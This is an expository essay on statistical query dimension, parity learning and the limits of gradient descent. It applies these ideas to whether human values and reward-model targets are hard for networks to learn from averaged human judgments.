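# Whether human values and natural goals have high statistical query dimension

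## Statistical queries, parities and gradient descent

In computational learning theory, the statistical query dimension of a set of rules measures how hard it is to find the right rule in the set when the only evidence is averages over many examples. Neural networks learn largely from such averages, because gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights to lower its average error. But an average can fail to reveal a rule that every example follows. The standard example is a parity, a rule whose answer depends on whether the number of 1s among chosen input bits is even or odd.

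If the goals that people care about resemble parities, a network that learns from human judgments may never find them, and may instead learn a simpler rule that agrees with the judgments most of the time. If human goals instead consist of parts that simple features already predict, training has a signal to follow from the first step. Which case holds matters for reward models, which developers train on human judgments to score outputs and then use to train or select another model's behaviour. Few authors have put the question in these terms, although the terms come from theory that is about three decades old.

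### Learning from averages

In ordinary learning theory, the learner receives labelled examples, each an input together with its correct answer. In the statistical query model, the learner instead chooses a function of an example and its label, and receives the approximate average of that function over the whole population of examples. Such a request is called a statistical query, and the error allowed in the answer is its tolerance, written t below. For example, the learner can ask for the error rate of its current hypothesis, which is the illustration Blum (2022) uses in *Characterizing SQ-learnability*, but it cannot ask for the label of an individual example.

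A learner with real examples can answer these queries by averaging over on the order of 1/t² examples, where t is the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples, but a tolerance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would take about 2²⁰⁰, which is more than anyone could collect. A learner therefore counts as efficient only if the number of queries and 1/t both stay below some fixed power of the size of the problem.

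The model began as a way to learn from data with wrong labels. If a random tenth of the labels are flipped, any one label may be wrong, but the averages shrink by a known proportion, so the learner can correct for the noise. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (journal version 1998), Kearns proved that any class of rules that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can also be learned efficiently from noisy examples. He also found that practically every class then known to be learnable from clean examples could also be learned from queries, with the notable exception of parities.

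### No credit for a near miss

If each bit is written as +1 when it is off and −1 when it is on, the parity of a chosen set of bits is their product, which is +1 when an even number of them are on and −1 when an odd number are. The correlation of two rules with values +1 and −1 is the average of their product. It is 0 when the rules agree half the time and 1 when they always agree.

Suppose there are three bits and the hidden rule is the parity of bits 1 and 2. A learner guesses bits 1 and 3, so one of its two bits is correct.

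| Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Hidden rule (1 and 2) | Guess (1 and 3) | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | yes |

The two rules agree in four of the eight rows, so the half-right guess does no better than chance. When the rules are multiplied together, bit 1 appears twice and cancels, leaving the product of bits 2 and 3, which is +1 as often as −1. For any two different parities, the shared bits cancel in the same way and at least one unshared bit remains. Flipping that bit reverses the sign of the product, so the inputs pair off and the average is 0. With a hidden set of ten bits, a guess that has nine of them right therefore scores exactly as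 well as a guess that has none. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learner cannot use the accuracy of a guessed parity to work out which of its bits are correct unless all of them are.

This assumes that all combinations of bits are equally likely. If each bit is instead independently off nine times in ten, its average is 0.8, counting off as 1 and on as −1. A guess with nine of the ten bits right leaves two bits unmatched, one in the guess and one in the hidden rule. Their product averages 0.64, so the guess agrees with the rule 82% of the time and again gets partial credit. The hardness therefore depends on both the rules and the distribution of inputs. Barak and colleagues list several works in which networks learn parities efficiently because the inputs have helpful structure.

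### Counting the queries

*Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1994) showed that the number of nearly uncorrelated rules in a class determines how hard the class is to learn from queries. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) defines the statistical query dimension of a class, relative to a distribution of inputs, as the largest number d such that the class contains d rules whose pairwise correlations all lie between −1/d and 1/d. The parities on n bits are mutually uncorrelated, so their dimension is 2ⁿ. For sparse parities, where the hidden set has k of the n bits, the dimension is the number of ways to choose k bits from n, a value that *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) also uses.

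The class here is the candidate class, the set of rules that the learner must tell apart given what it starts with. Misiakiewicz (2025), in *A Short Tutorial on the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning*, stresses that a lower bound needs such a set, since a program can print a single known target without looking at any data. Whether a single fixed function can be hard for an ordinary network to learn is a separate question.

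A large dimension makes learning slow because each query reveals only limited information. A label has only two values, so any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that is the correlation between the label and some function h of the input, with h between −1 and +1. The first part doesn't help identify the true candidate. In effect, the learner chooses h and receives an approximate value for its correlation with the hidden parity.

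Now picture functions as arrows, as Blum does in his lectures, with correlation as the dot product. The parities are arrows of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and h is an arrow of length at most 1. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

sum over all parities of (correlation of h with that parity)² = average of h² ≤ 1.

If m parities each have a correlation with h of at least t in absolute value, the squares of those correlations add up to at least m·t². That sum cannot exceed 1, so m is at most 1/t². For every other candidate, the true correlation is smaller than t in absolute value, so 0 is an acceptable answer. A reply of 0 therefore rules out at most 1/t² candidates.

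If a parity depends on a hidden set of ten out of 100 bits, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query eliminates at most 10,000 of them, so in the worst case the learner needs at least about 1.7 × 10⁹ queries. The general theorem in Reyzin's survey, which allows for slight correlations between the rules, gives half that number. Before reaching that point, the learner doesn't have even a rough version of the rule, because any hypothesis it holds is noticeably correlated with at most 10,000 candidates.

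If the hidden set has only three bits (k = 3), there are 161,700 candidates and the same bound is only 17 queries. A learner can test the candidates one at a time in at most 161,700 queries, which a computer can do easily. A sparse parity is therefore a serious obstacle only when k is more than a handful.

The ten-bit problem requires little evidence in principle. Each random labelled example eliminates about half of the remaining candidates, and 44 halvings reduce 17 trillion candidates to one. Sixty examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the hidden set, given time to check every candidate against them, but the averages do not preserve this information.

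Conversely, if the dimension is small, the learner can find a rule that correlates with the target. It takes a largest possible collection of nearly uncorrelated rules from the class and queries the target's correlation with each. Blum proves that at least one correlation must be noticeable, because a target nearly uncorrelated with every rule could have been added to make a larger collection.

### Why a gradient is a query

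Let f(x) be the network's output on input x and y the correct label, and let the loss be the squared difference (f(x) − y)². For any one weight w, the slope of the average loss is

2 × average of [f(x) · ∂f/∂w] − 2 × average of [y · ∂f/∂w].

Only the second average contains the label. It is the correlation between the label and a function of the input, so rescaling it to the right range makes it a statistical query. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses this split to show that a series of correlation queries can reproduce a full run of gradient descent if each step follows the exact average gradient plus a little random noise. The counting bound therefore applies to this method, which needs either exponentially many steps or exponentially small noise to learn an arbitrary parity.

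The bound counts queries, though, and a gradient contains one query for every weight. A network with a million weights makes a million queries per step, so it makes 1.7 × 10⁹ queries in only 1,700 steps. Nothing in training spreads those queries evenly over the candidates, and a real network may need far more than the minimum, but at this size the bound alone rules out very little. The bound rises fast, however. Ten hidden bits among 1,000 make about 2.6 × 10²³ candidates and require at least 2.6 × 10¹⁹ queries, or 26 trillion steps for the same network. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* makes the trade-off between queries and network size precise for one family of learners by converting query bounds into a minimum effective width. Below that width, the gradients are zero for all the different targets, so training cannot distinguish them.

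*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent on the full average loss cannot learn, in polynomially many steps, the class of all functions that modest networks can express. The only reason is that the class contains parities. Most functions in the class may still be easy to learn, and the theorem does not establish whether any particular target that people care about is one of the hard ones.

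### Where the comparison breaks down

A learner that sees individual examples can quickly find a parity. Each bit is 1 when on and 0 when off, and has an unknown (c₁, c₂ and so on) that equals 1 if the bit is in the hidden set and 0 otherwise. An example with only bits 1 and 3 on and an odd label gives the equation c₁ + c₃ = 1, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With 100 bits, 100 independent equations determine all the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds them in an instant.

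Elimination depends on perfect labels. It adds equations together, so a wrong label spreads through the whole calculation. When a constant fraction of labels is wrong, the best general method that Reyzin reports takes time on the order of 2^(n/log n), and he notes that it is widely believed no efficient method exists. Labels from human judgment are never perfectly clean, so elimination seems to offer only a limited way around the statistical query limits for human values.

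Stochastic gradient descent, the version used in practice, is harder to classify because each step uses a small batch of examples. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) places noisy gradient descent in the statistical query model, but stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time in the ordinary example-based model, which is strictly stronger. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) locates a boundary between the two models. With b examples in a batch, a learner that can read batch averages with error below 1/(2b) can imitate any learner that sees individual examples. The average of a yes-or-no quantity over b examples moves in steps of 1/b, so a reading accurate to within half a step reveals the exact count, and enough exact counts reveal the examples. For a batch of 1,000, the threshold is 0.0005, and ordinary computer arithmetic is far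 more precise than that.

Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, show that exact stochastic gradient descent can in principle learn parities from a carefully constructed starting point. They also prove that training fails when it starts from random weights and each step includes a tiny amount of noise, or when each example may alter only a limited part of the network. Practitioners start from random weights rather than building the special starting point.

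Abbe and Sandon generated images on a 13 × 13 grid, colouring each square black with probability one half, and labelled each image by whether it had an even or an odd number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers learned to label 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. With only one network and 1,000 training images, the experiment is little more than an illustration. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that the labels people usually want for images are different in kind because they correlate with one another and with crude features. Their example is that the objects in a picture correlate with whether it is outdoors, which correlates with a blue pixel in the top left corner.

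### What trained networks do

Barak and colleagues published the clearest early results on sparse parities in 2022, and the results were better than a pessimist would have predicted. They trained 15 network configurations on 10, 20 or 30 bits (n) with hidden sets of two, three or four bits (k). The networks were given no information that the hidden set was small. For every combination, the researchers found a learning rate at which at least five of 25 random trials reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. These are small problems (there are 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of 30), and the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, which is close to the minimum set by the query bound.

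Accuracy typically stayed at chance for a long time and then rose sharply. Barak and colleagues argue that the network was making gradual progress during this time, rather than searching blindly until it got lucky. Blind search would sometimes succeed immediately, which never happened in a million trials. The time to succeed also depended much more on the random starting weights than on which examples arrived. They attribute the progress to a slight difference in the gradients. Multiplying the label by a bit in the hidden set cancels that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit leaves a parity of k + 1. A typical neuron correlates a little more with the smaller parity, so the weights on the relevant bits are updated slightly differently at each step, long before accuracy changes.

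This fits the counting argument. A wrongly guessed parity has no correlation with the hidden one, but a neuron can correlate very faintly with many parities at once, including the hidden one. The difference in the gradients shrinks roughly as n to the power −(k − 1)/2 for k hidden bits among n. With ten hidden bits among 100, no batch of practical size would reveal it.

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared plain multilayer networks with Transformers, the architecture behind language models, on parities whose hidden set contains about half of all the bits. Given 10,000 training steps, the plain networks reliably learned parities on up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and on up to 22 bits from 80,000. The Transformers also managed 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but more data made them worse. On 18 bits, their accuracy on new inputs was 76% with 8,000 training examples and 50% with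 80,000. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, accuracy with 80,000 examples rose to 100%. On 22 bits, a Transformer reached only 70% with 240,000 examples and 300,000 steps. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 bits out of 22, few enough for a simple program to check them all.

Another of Paren's experiments is closer to learning from human judgments, which offer many easy partial cues. He gave the networks five weak features, each a small parity that matched the label 60% of the time, and one larger parity that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network mostly failed to use the perfect feature once it spanned ten bits or more. With unlimited fresh examples, the plain networks improved and the Transformers often did worse. When some of the labels were wrong, the Transformers instead did better than the plain networks, provided the parity was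 small. The comparison between architectures is only rough, because the models were tiny by current standards, and the Transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings. It is more informative that both struggled with such small parities.

### Better than chance, and accurate

Everything so far concerns weak learning, which means doing measurably better than chance. The statistical query dimension measures only how hard weak learning is, so a class can have a low dimension and still be practically impossible to learn well.

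In an example from Reyzin, the answer is yes if the first bit is on or if a hidden parity comes out as yes. The first bit is on for half the inputs, and the parity is yes for half of the rest, so a learner that always answers yes is right 75% of the time. Any two rules in the class also agree on 75% of inputs, so the dimension is tiny. But to do noticeably better than 75%, the learner has to find the parity, which takes exponentially many queries. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) gives the less artificial example of monotone rules, in which switching a bit on never turns a yes into a no. When all inputs are equally likely, learning these rules weakly takes polynomially many queries, but learning them accurately takes exponentially many.

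This is consistent with the known result that boosting turns a weak learner into an accurate one by retraining it on the cases it gets wrong. Boosting requires the weak learner to beat chance on every distribution of inputs, including distributions made up mostly of its own past mistakes. In Reyzin's example, those mistakes all lie where the first bit is off, and there the rule is just a parity.

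Feldman fixes this with a finer measure that takes the required accuracy into account. For each guess the learner might hold, he discards the candidates that the guess already matches closely enough, subtracts the guess from each of the others, and counts how many of the remainders are nearly uncorrelated. The measure is the largest such count over all guesses. In the example, one possible guess predicts yes when the first bit is on and makes no prediction otherwise. Subtracting it from each candidate leaves zero where the first bit is on and a pure parity where it is off, so the count rises from a very small number to one that grows exponentially with the number of bits.

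## What it would mean for a goal to have high statistical query dimension

Here, a goal is a rule that assigns each situation a verdict, such as acceptable or unacceptable. Statistical query dimension is a property of a class of rules, so a single rule cannot have a high one. A class with one member has dimension 1, because a learner with only one rule to choose from needs no queries. As Shoshani and Shamir note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025), a proof that one fixed function is hard to learn must instead concern a particular kind of learner.

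Whether human values have a high statistical query dimension can therefore depend on which goals the learner must tell apart, how often each situation comes up, and what features describe the situations. Anyone who asks the question has to specify all three.

### Which goals the learner must tell apart

Suppose that 100 yes-or-no facts describe an act, and that the act is acceptable when an even number of a certain ten facts hold. This rule is unrealistic, but it makes the counting easy. If the learner has no idea which ten facts matter, there are 1.7 × 10¹³ candidate rules. If it already knows that the ten come from a list of 12 morally relevant facts, the same rule is one of only 66 candidates, which it can test one at a time.

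For human values, an obvious class to consider is the values of actual people. Its dimension is probably very small, because people agree about most ordinary cases. If any two people agree on at least 80% of situations, the correlation between their values is at least 0.6. A dimension of 2 or more requires two rules with a correlation of at most 0.5, so this class would have dimension 1. Even then, the disagreements might be very hard to learn, in which case Feldman's finer measure, which takes the required accuracy into account, would be high.

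At the other extreme, the class could contain every set of values that any mind might have. It would then include all the parities, so its dimension would be enormous regardless of what humans are like. A more useful class lies between these extremes and contains the goals that are still possible given what the learner knows before it sees any human judgments. A language model's prior knowledge includes whatever it learned from its training text.

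### Which situations it meets

Lopsided inputs give partial credit to a half-right guess at a parity, and they also let a learner find the relevant bits one by one. Suppose the parity depends on ten hidden bits out of 100, and every bit is again off nine times in ten, for an average of 0.8. The label times a hidden bit is a parity of nine bits, which averages 0.8⁹, or about 0.134. The label times an irrelevant bit is a parity of eleven, which averages about 0.086. A learner with a tolerance of 0.01 can detect that difference and find all ten bits with 100 queries. But if each bit is off only 55% of the time, its average is 0.1, and the two figures fall to 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹, which no practical number of examples could separate.

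Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) prove in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* that a two-layer network can learn functions of a small, fixed number of bits, including parities, when each input bit has a random bias. The number of examples needed grows as the square of the total number of bits. They conclude that hard cases are rare, and suggest that noise in nature may explain part of the success of gradient-based learning. However, as the arithmetic above shows, the signal can fade quickly when more bits matter or the biases are slight.

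The choice of training distribution can affect whether a network learns a rule, even when the test distribution stays the same. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) reports training a two-layer network on a parity of 25 bits out of 50, with up to 5% of the labels flipped, and testing it on inputs where all combinations were equally likely. Training on inputs from the test distribution failed even after a million steps. The network did learn the rule, and applied it correctly to the test inputs, when half of the training inputs instead came from a distribution where each bit was off 98% of the time. Training only on these mostly-off inputs did not generalize to the test inputs, likely because they have an average of 0.5 relevant bits on, so the network almost never sees many on at once. If values behaved like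 this, a learner could find out which facts matter from judgments about everyday life, but a learner that saw only everyday life could still fail where many of those facts occur together.

### What features describe the situations

We can describe the same situations using running products of the original bits, so that new feature 1 is bit 1, new feature 2 is bit 1 times bit 2, new feature 3 is the product of the first three bits, and so on. This loses no information, since each bit after the first is the product of two neighboring new features. Bit 3, for example, is new feature 2 times new feature 3. The parity of the first ten bits is now new feature 10, which a learner can find at once. But the parity of bits 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which was a product of five features, is now a product of ten.

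Describing the situations with different features does not change the correlation between two rules, provided the new description loses no information. A fixed list of rules therefore keeps its statistical query dimension. Features matter because people usually define the candidate class in terms of them, so "all parities of ten features" refers to different rules when the features change. They also matter because an untrained network starts from weighted sums of its input features, so it finds some rules much sooner than others.

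There is some evidence that this matters for human judgments. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023) trained agents to choose among actions described in text, with rewards based on people's value judgments. Agents that represented similarities between actions more as humans do generalised better and explored more safely. The result held for morality and ten other aspects of value, including honesty and fairness. However, the study compares representations and doesn't give a dimension for any of them.

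### One function that is hard on its own

The full parity, which is the parity of all the bits in an input, is a useful test of the single-function problem. Only one such function exists for each input length, so it is trivial to learn in the statistical query model, yet it is still hard for ordinary networks to learn.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that a two-layer network can learn the full parity in polynomially many steps if its first-layer weights start as a random mix of +1s and −1s. If those weights are instead drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the same method does no better than guessing unless it runs for exponentially many steps.

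The difference arises because a neuron with weights of +1 and −1 computes a sum that reveals exactly how many input bits differ in sign from its weights. Whether that number is even or odd determines the full parity, apart from a sign that depends only on the weights. Every neuron therefore starts with some information about the answer, and training only has to combine this information across neurons. With Gaussian weights, the sum reveals the count only approximately. In experiments with 50 bits, adding a little Gaussian noise to the ±1 weights still allowed some learning, but larger amounts prevented it. Starting weights drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2 also failed, so the ±1 start looks like a special case.

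To explain the failure, Abbe and colleagues define gradient alignment as the squared distance between two average gradients of a network, one computed with the true labels and the other with labels set by coin flips. Both gradients are computed at the network's random starting weights, and the squared distance is averaged over those weights. The term is unrelated to aligning AI with human intentions. If the gradient alignment is close to zero, the first training step is almost the same whether the labels follow the rule or are random.

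One small first step proves little, so Abbe and colleagues also follow an imaginary twin network that trains on coin flips throughout. They show that if the gradient alignment stays below some value ε all along the twin's path, the real network ends up statistically close to the twin. Its accuracy is then at most

1/2 + T√ε / (2τ),

where T is the number of steps and τ is the size of the random noise added at each step. With a million steps, τ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻²⁰, the limit is 50.5%. For the full parity with Gaussian weights, ε shrinks exponentially as the number of bits grows.

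The full proof covers only the correlation loss, which rewards outputs that match the sign of the label. Under that loss, coin-flip labels give an average gradient of zero, so the twin drifts at random and is easy to analyse. The alignment also stayed small in experiments that trained a single neuron on random labels with the hinge loss, a common loss for yes-or-no labels, but that case has no proof.

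Shoshani and Shamir reach a similar conclusion for any fixed parity that is large enough, using networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian starting weights. For a network with 3,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons, starting weights of typical size 1 and a million training steps, their guarantee applies only when the parity has at least about 2,200 bits. Real training fails on much shorter parities, as the 50-bit experiments show. Still, we can conclude little from either theorem about a rule that combines ten facts.

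*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) gives a related explanation of why stochastic gradient descent fails to learn functions that depend on a few hidden directions in the input. According to the paper, the starting weights barely overlap with those directions, the overlap stays small for many steps, and the loss hardly moves.

### Speaking of "the" human value function

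Gradient alignment can define what it means for the human value function to be hard to learn by itself, without requiring anyone to choose a candidate class. To test whether it is hard to learn in this sense, one could fix a network, its starting weights, a loss and a set of situations, then check whether human judgments produce a different gradient from coin flips.

A single function can also generate a class. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, use the fact that a newly initialized network usually treats its inputs alike, so if it can learn one rule, it can equally well learn every version of that rule with the inputs rearranged. The class consists of the original goal and all these rearranged versions. For fully connected networks trained with noisy gradient descent from a symmetric random start, they show that a function of bits is weakly learnable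 only if it correlates noticeably with a parity of very few bits or of nearly all of them. Human verdicts would easily meet this condition if a single fact, such as whether someone gets hurt, predicts them at all. The argument can't show that the full parity is hard to learn, because rearranging the inputs leaves it unchanged.

Neither approach fully applies to a pretrained language model. Its inputs are no longer interchangeable, since it already treats "betrayed" differently from "Tuesday", and its weights are not the random draw that the theorems assume. Gradient alignment would still be worth measuring, but a low value would only be a warning sign. A high value would show that training can pick up some part of the goal, though it could still miss another part.

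### Long descriptions and hard rules

The best-known claim about the complexity of human values concerns description length. *Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes the thesis that the goals we want AI systems to have are complex in the Kolmogorov sense, meaning that even the shortest program that produces them is long. In support, it cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, such as life, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom, and argues that the items don't reduce to one another.

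Description length and statistical query dimension can come apart in either direction. The table assumes that all combinations of facts are equally likely.

| Goal | Bits needed to state it | Dimension of the class | Learning from averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant fact out of 100 | about 7 | 100 | easy |
| Parity of 10 hidden facts out of 100 | about 44 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | hard |
| Weighted sum of 1,000 considerations, 10 bits per weight | 10,000 | about 1,000 | easy |
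| Parity of any hidden set out of 10,000 facts | 10,000 | 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | hard |

The weighted sum is easy to learn because each consideration correlates with the label on its own. If the label is the sum itself, the average of its product with a consideration is exactly that consideration's weight, so 1,000 queries recover the whole goal. If the label is only a yes or no and the weights are equal, each consideration still has a correlation of about 0.025 with the label, which tens of thousands of examples would reveal. A learner that knows half of the weights also does better than chance, unlike one that knows half of the variables in a parity.

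Short descriptions limit the statistical query dimension of a class of goals. If every goal in the class takes exactly 44 bits to state, the class has at most 2⁴⁴ members, so its dimension is at most 2⁴⁴. This limit is about 17 trillion, so the dimension can still be very high.

The complexity-of-value thesis therefore does not imply a high statistical query dimension, and its main proponent, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, has rejected a similar reading. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he imagines a machine that makes a chosen outcome happen. A man asks it to move his mother as far as possible from the centre of a burning building, and it blows up the building with her inside. Each correction to the wish still omits something, because the man's judgment depends on many things he never thought to mention. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that the essay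 concerns the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters for what an AI would have to want. He says it was never an argument that a superintelligence could not predict or understand those values.

Arbital raises a different worry about learning, which is that the labelled examples may not contain the distinctions needed to settle every detail of what people value. In that case no learner could recover the missing details, however much computing power it had. With a hidden parity, the examples contain the full answer, but it is hard to extract. More varied examples would fix the first problem, but whether they would help with the second depends on whether they change the averages.

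### The nearest attempts at measurement

Nobody appears to have measured the statistical query dimension of human values for any choice of class, distribution and features. The closest formal work is about other quantities.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask which classes of reward functions a system can learn well enough to pick a good response from several candidates. A class is learnable in their sense exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the size of the largest set of prompts, each with two responses, such that for every way of marking one response in each pair as good and the other as bad, some reward function in the class fits that marking.

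Alignment dimension concerns how many examples a learner needs when computing time is unlimited, and it can be much smaller than statistical query dimension. For a class of reward functions to have alignment dimension d, it must contain a different function for each of the 2ᵈ ways to mark some set of d pairs. The 2¹⁰⁰ parities on 100 bits therefore have an alignment dimension of at most 100, while their statistical query dimension is 2¹⁰⁰. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) applies the older VC dimension to moral learning. VC dimension also concerns the number of examples, and for these parities it is at most 100.

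Survey researchers use "dimension" in another sense. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a study of whether reward models can adapt to different people's values, relies on earlier findings, based on surveys from more than 90 countries, that two axes explain 70–75% of the variation in values across cultures. Two axes may summarise how populations differ, but that doesn't show how hard it is to learn the rule behind one person's verdicts.

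### Three views

Without a measurement, people argue from what they think values are like. Optimists think the goals people care about consist of parts that simple features already predict. *but exactly how complex and fragile*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an informal case for this by comparing values to faces. Nobody can write down a good definition of a face, but machine learning can learn one from examples. By this analogy, a trained model is unlikely to leave consciousness out of the things that matter, just as it is unlikely to leave the nostrils off a face. The comparison shows that a rule can be easy to learn even when it is hard to write down, but it doesn't show that values are such a rule. The parts of a face are visible and tend to occur together, and the dispute is over whether the same is true of moral considerations.

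The pessimistic view is that verdicts depend on combinations whose parts predict nothing separately. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) takes a similar view, suggesting that human values may be impossible to learn efficiently because they are contradictory. Contradiction is a weak reason, because inconsistent verdicts act partly like noisy labels, which learning from averages can tolerate. A stronger argument would identify a process in human thinking that gives no partial answers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* thinks it plausible that the brain runs some long sequential processes of this kind, but notes that most of what we can discover about human thought is highly parallel, and does not lean either way.

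Reward models already predict human verdicts better than chance, which would be impossible if the pessimistic view held in its pure form. The more plausible version is that the goal is mixed, meaning that simple features predict the verdict in most cases and a hard-to-learn condition decides the rest. Suppose simple features settle 95% of cases and a hidden parity settles the other 5%. A learner that finds only the simple part and guesses at the rest is right 97.5% of the time. Any two candidate goals also agree in 97.5% of cases, so the class has dimension 1, and the gradient alignment may be large from the start. The goal therefore looks easy by either measure. The optimistic and mixed views differ only on the remaining 5%, where accuracy should climb as human judgments accumulate if the optimistic view is right, and stay near chance if the mixed view is right.

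## The case that natural goals are built from simple, correlated parts

The optimistic view rests on a more general argument than the comparison with faces. People apply their values to new situations in seconds or minutes, so they presumably have some quick procedure for doing so. Any quick procedure breaks down into small steps that each handle only a few pieces of information. If human goals consist of such small parts, the argument goes, a network can find the parts and combine them. Tomaso Poggio, who studies learning theory at MIT, and several colleagues have worked out the mathematics, though not for human values. The argument also requires that the parts be detectable in averages over examples.

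### Small functions of a few inputs

A function is compositionally sparse if it breaks down into a modest number of smaller functions, each with only a few inputs. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) requires that the number of smaller functions grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs to the whole function, and that the number of inputs to each smaller function stay below a constant. Judging a broken promise, for example, might take one small function to decide whether the promise was binding, another to decide whether keeping it would have hurt someone, and a third to combine the two answers.

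*Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* (Poggio and Fraser, 2024) argues that this property explains much of the success of neural networks, and that every efficiently computable function has it. A function is efficiently computable if a computer can evaluate it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) bases the proof on the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a short list of rules.

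A Turing machine's computation can be written as a grid, with each row showing the whole tape after one step. The head moves at most one cell per step, so each entry depends only on about three entries in the row above. A small piece of a neural network can compute each entry from those few. A computation of 1,000 steps fills a grid of roughly a million entries, so a deep network of about that size can compute the whole function.

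Compositional sparsity can greatly reduce the number of parameters a network needs. Poggio (2026) calculates in *A Perspective* that approximating an arbitrary smooth function of 1,000 inputs to within 0.1 can take on the order of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ parameters. By the formula that Danhofer and colleagues give, a deep network that mirrors the structure of a compositionally sparse function needs on the order of 100,000.

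Poggio expects language and reasoning to break down into small parts, but thinks that emotions, drives and internal bodily states may not. Since people's values draw heavily on their emotions, some values might fall outside the theory. However, he offers this only as a possibility, and a goal only needs to capture people's judgments of what is good or bad, which may be much simpler than the bodily processes behind them. If some values did fall outside the theory, no efficient program could compute those judgments. That is a different problem from high statistical query dimension, since a hidden parity is easy to compute but hard to find.

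### Parity is compositionally sparse too

Danhofer and colleagues state that a function can be easy to represent and still be hard to learn. They cite a 1986 theorem that if one-way functions exist, there are circuits of modest size that no efficient method can learn from examples. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them.

Parity shows the same thing for learning from averages, without any unproven assumption. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* builds a parity as a tree of two-input gates that each output whether their inputs differ. A parity of ten bits needs only nine gates. Poggio's own example of a compositionally sparse function multiplies eight numbers in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. If the numbers are all +1 or −1, this is a parity of eight bits.

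The class of compositionally sparse functions therefore contains every parity, so its statistical query dimension is enormous. Knowing only that human goals belong to this class does not help us decide whether training can find them.

A learner can get around the problem if it is given the intermediate results. Danhofer and colleagues point out that a network can learn any efficiently computable function if it gets separate training data for each of the small functions that make it up. For a parity of ten hidden bits out of 100, those data could show whether the number of ones is odd after the first relevant bit, after the second, and so on. Each result depends only on the previous one and one new bit, so the learner has at most 100 candidates to test at each step. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that written chains of reasoning help language models for this reason.

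People also supply intermediate results when they give reasons, for example by saying that a patient was too confused to consent. A learner that has only the verdicts lacks these results, and can find the parts of a goal only if each part has a detectable effect on the averages.

### Parts that leave a trace

*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) makes this requirement formal. It studies functions computed by a tree of two-input gates, and requires every gate that affects the output to correlate noticeably with the label. If this condition holds and the input bits are independent, a form of gradient descent that trains one layer at a time learns the function in polynomial time. Without the condition, every gradient-based method fails. The learner gets a lot of help in the positive result, because the network is built with the same tree shape as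 the function and doesn't have to learn which inputs go together.

They also trained an ordinary small network on a parity of five bits out of 128. The network learned nothing when each bit was on half the time, but reached perfect accuracy when each bit was on 60% of the time. At 60%, a relevant bit has a correlation of only 0.0016 with the label, but that is 25 times the correlation for an irrelevant bit. Cornacchia and colleagues later proved the same effect for random biases.

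The kind of gate matters as much as the distribution. If all inputs are equally likely, an "and" gate matches each of its inputs three times in four, and so does an "or" gate. A gate that outputs whether its inputs differ matches each of them only half the time, which is no better than chance. Moral rules often use "and", "or" and "unless", which all make the verdict correlate with individual facts. To be uncorrelated with the verdict, a fact would have to count against an act about as often as it counts in its favour. A fact that decides the verdict by itself but points the opposite way in one case out of five still has a correlation of 0.6 with the verdict.

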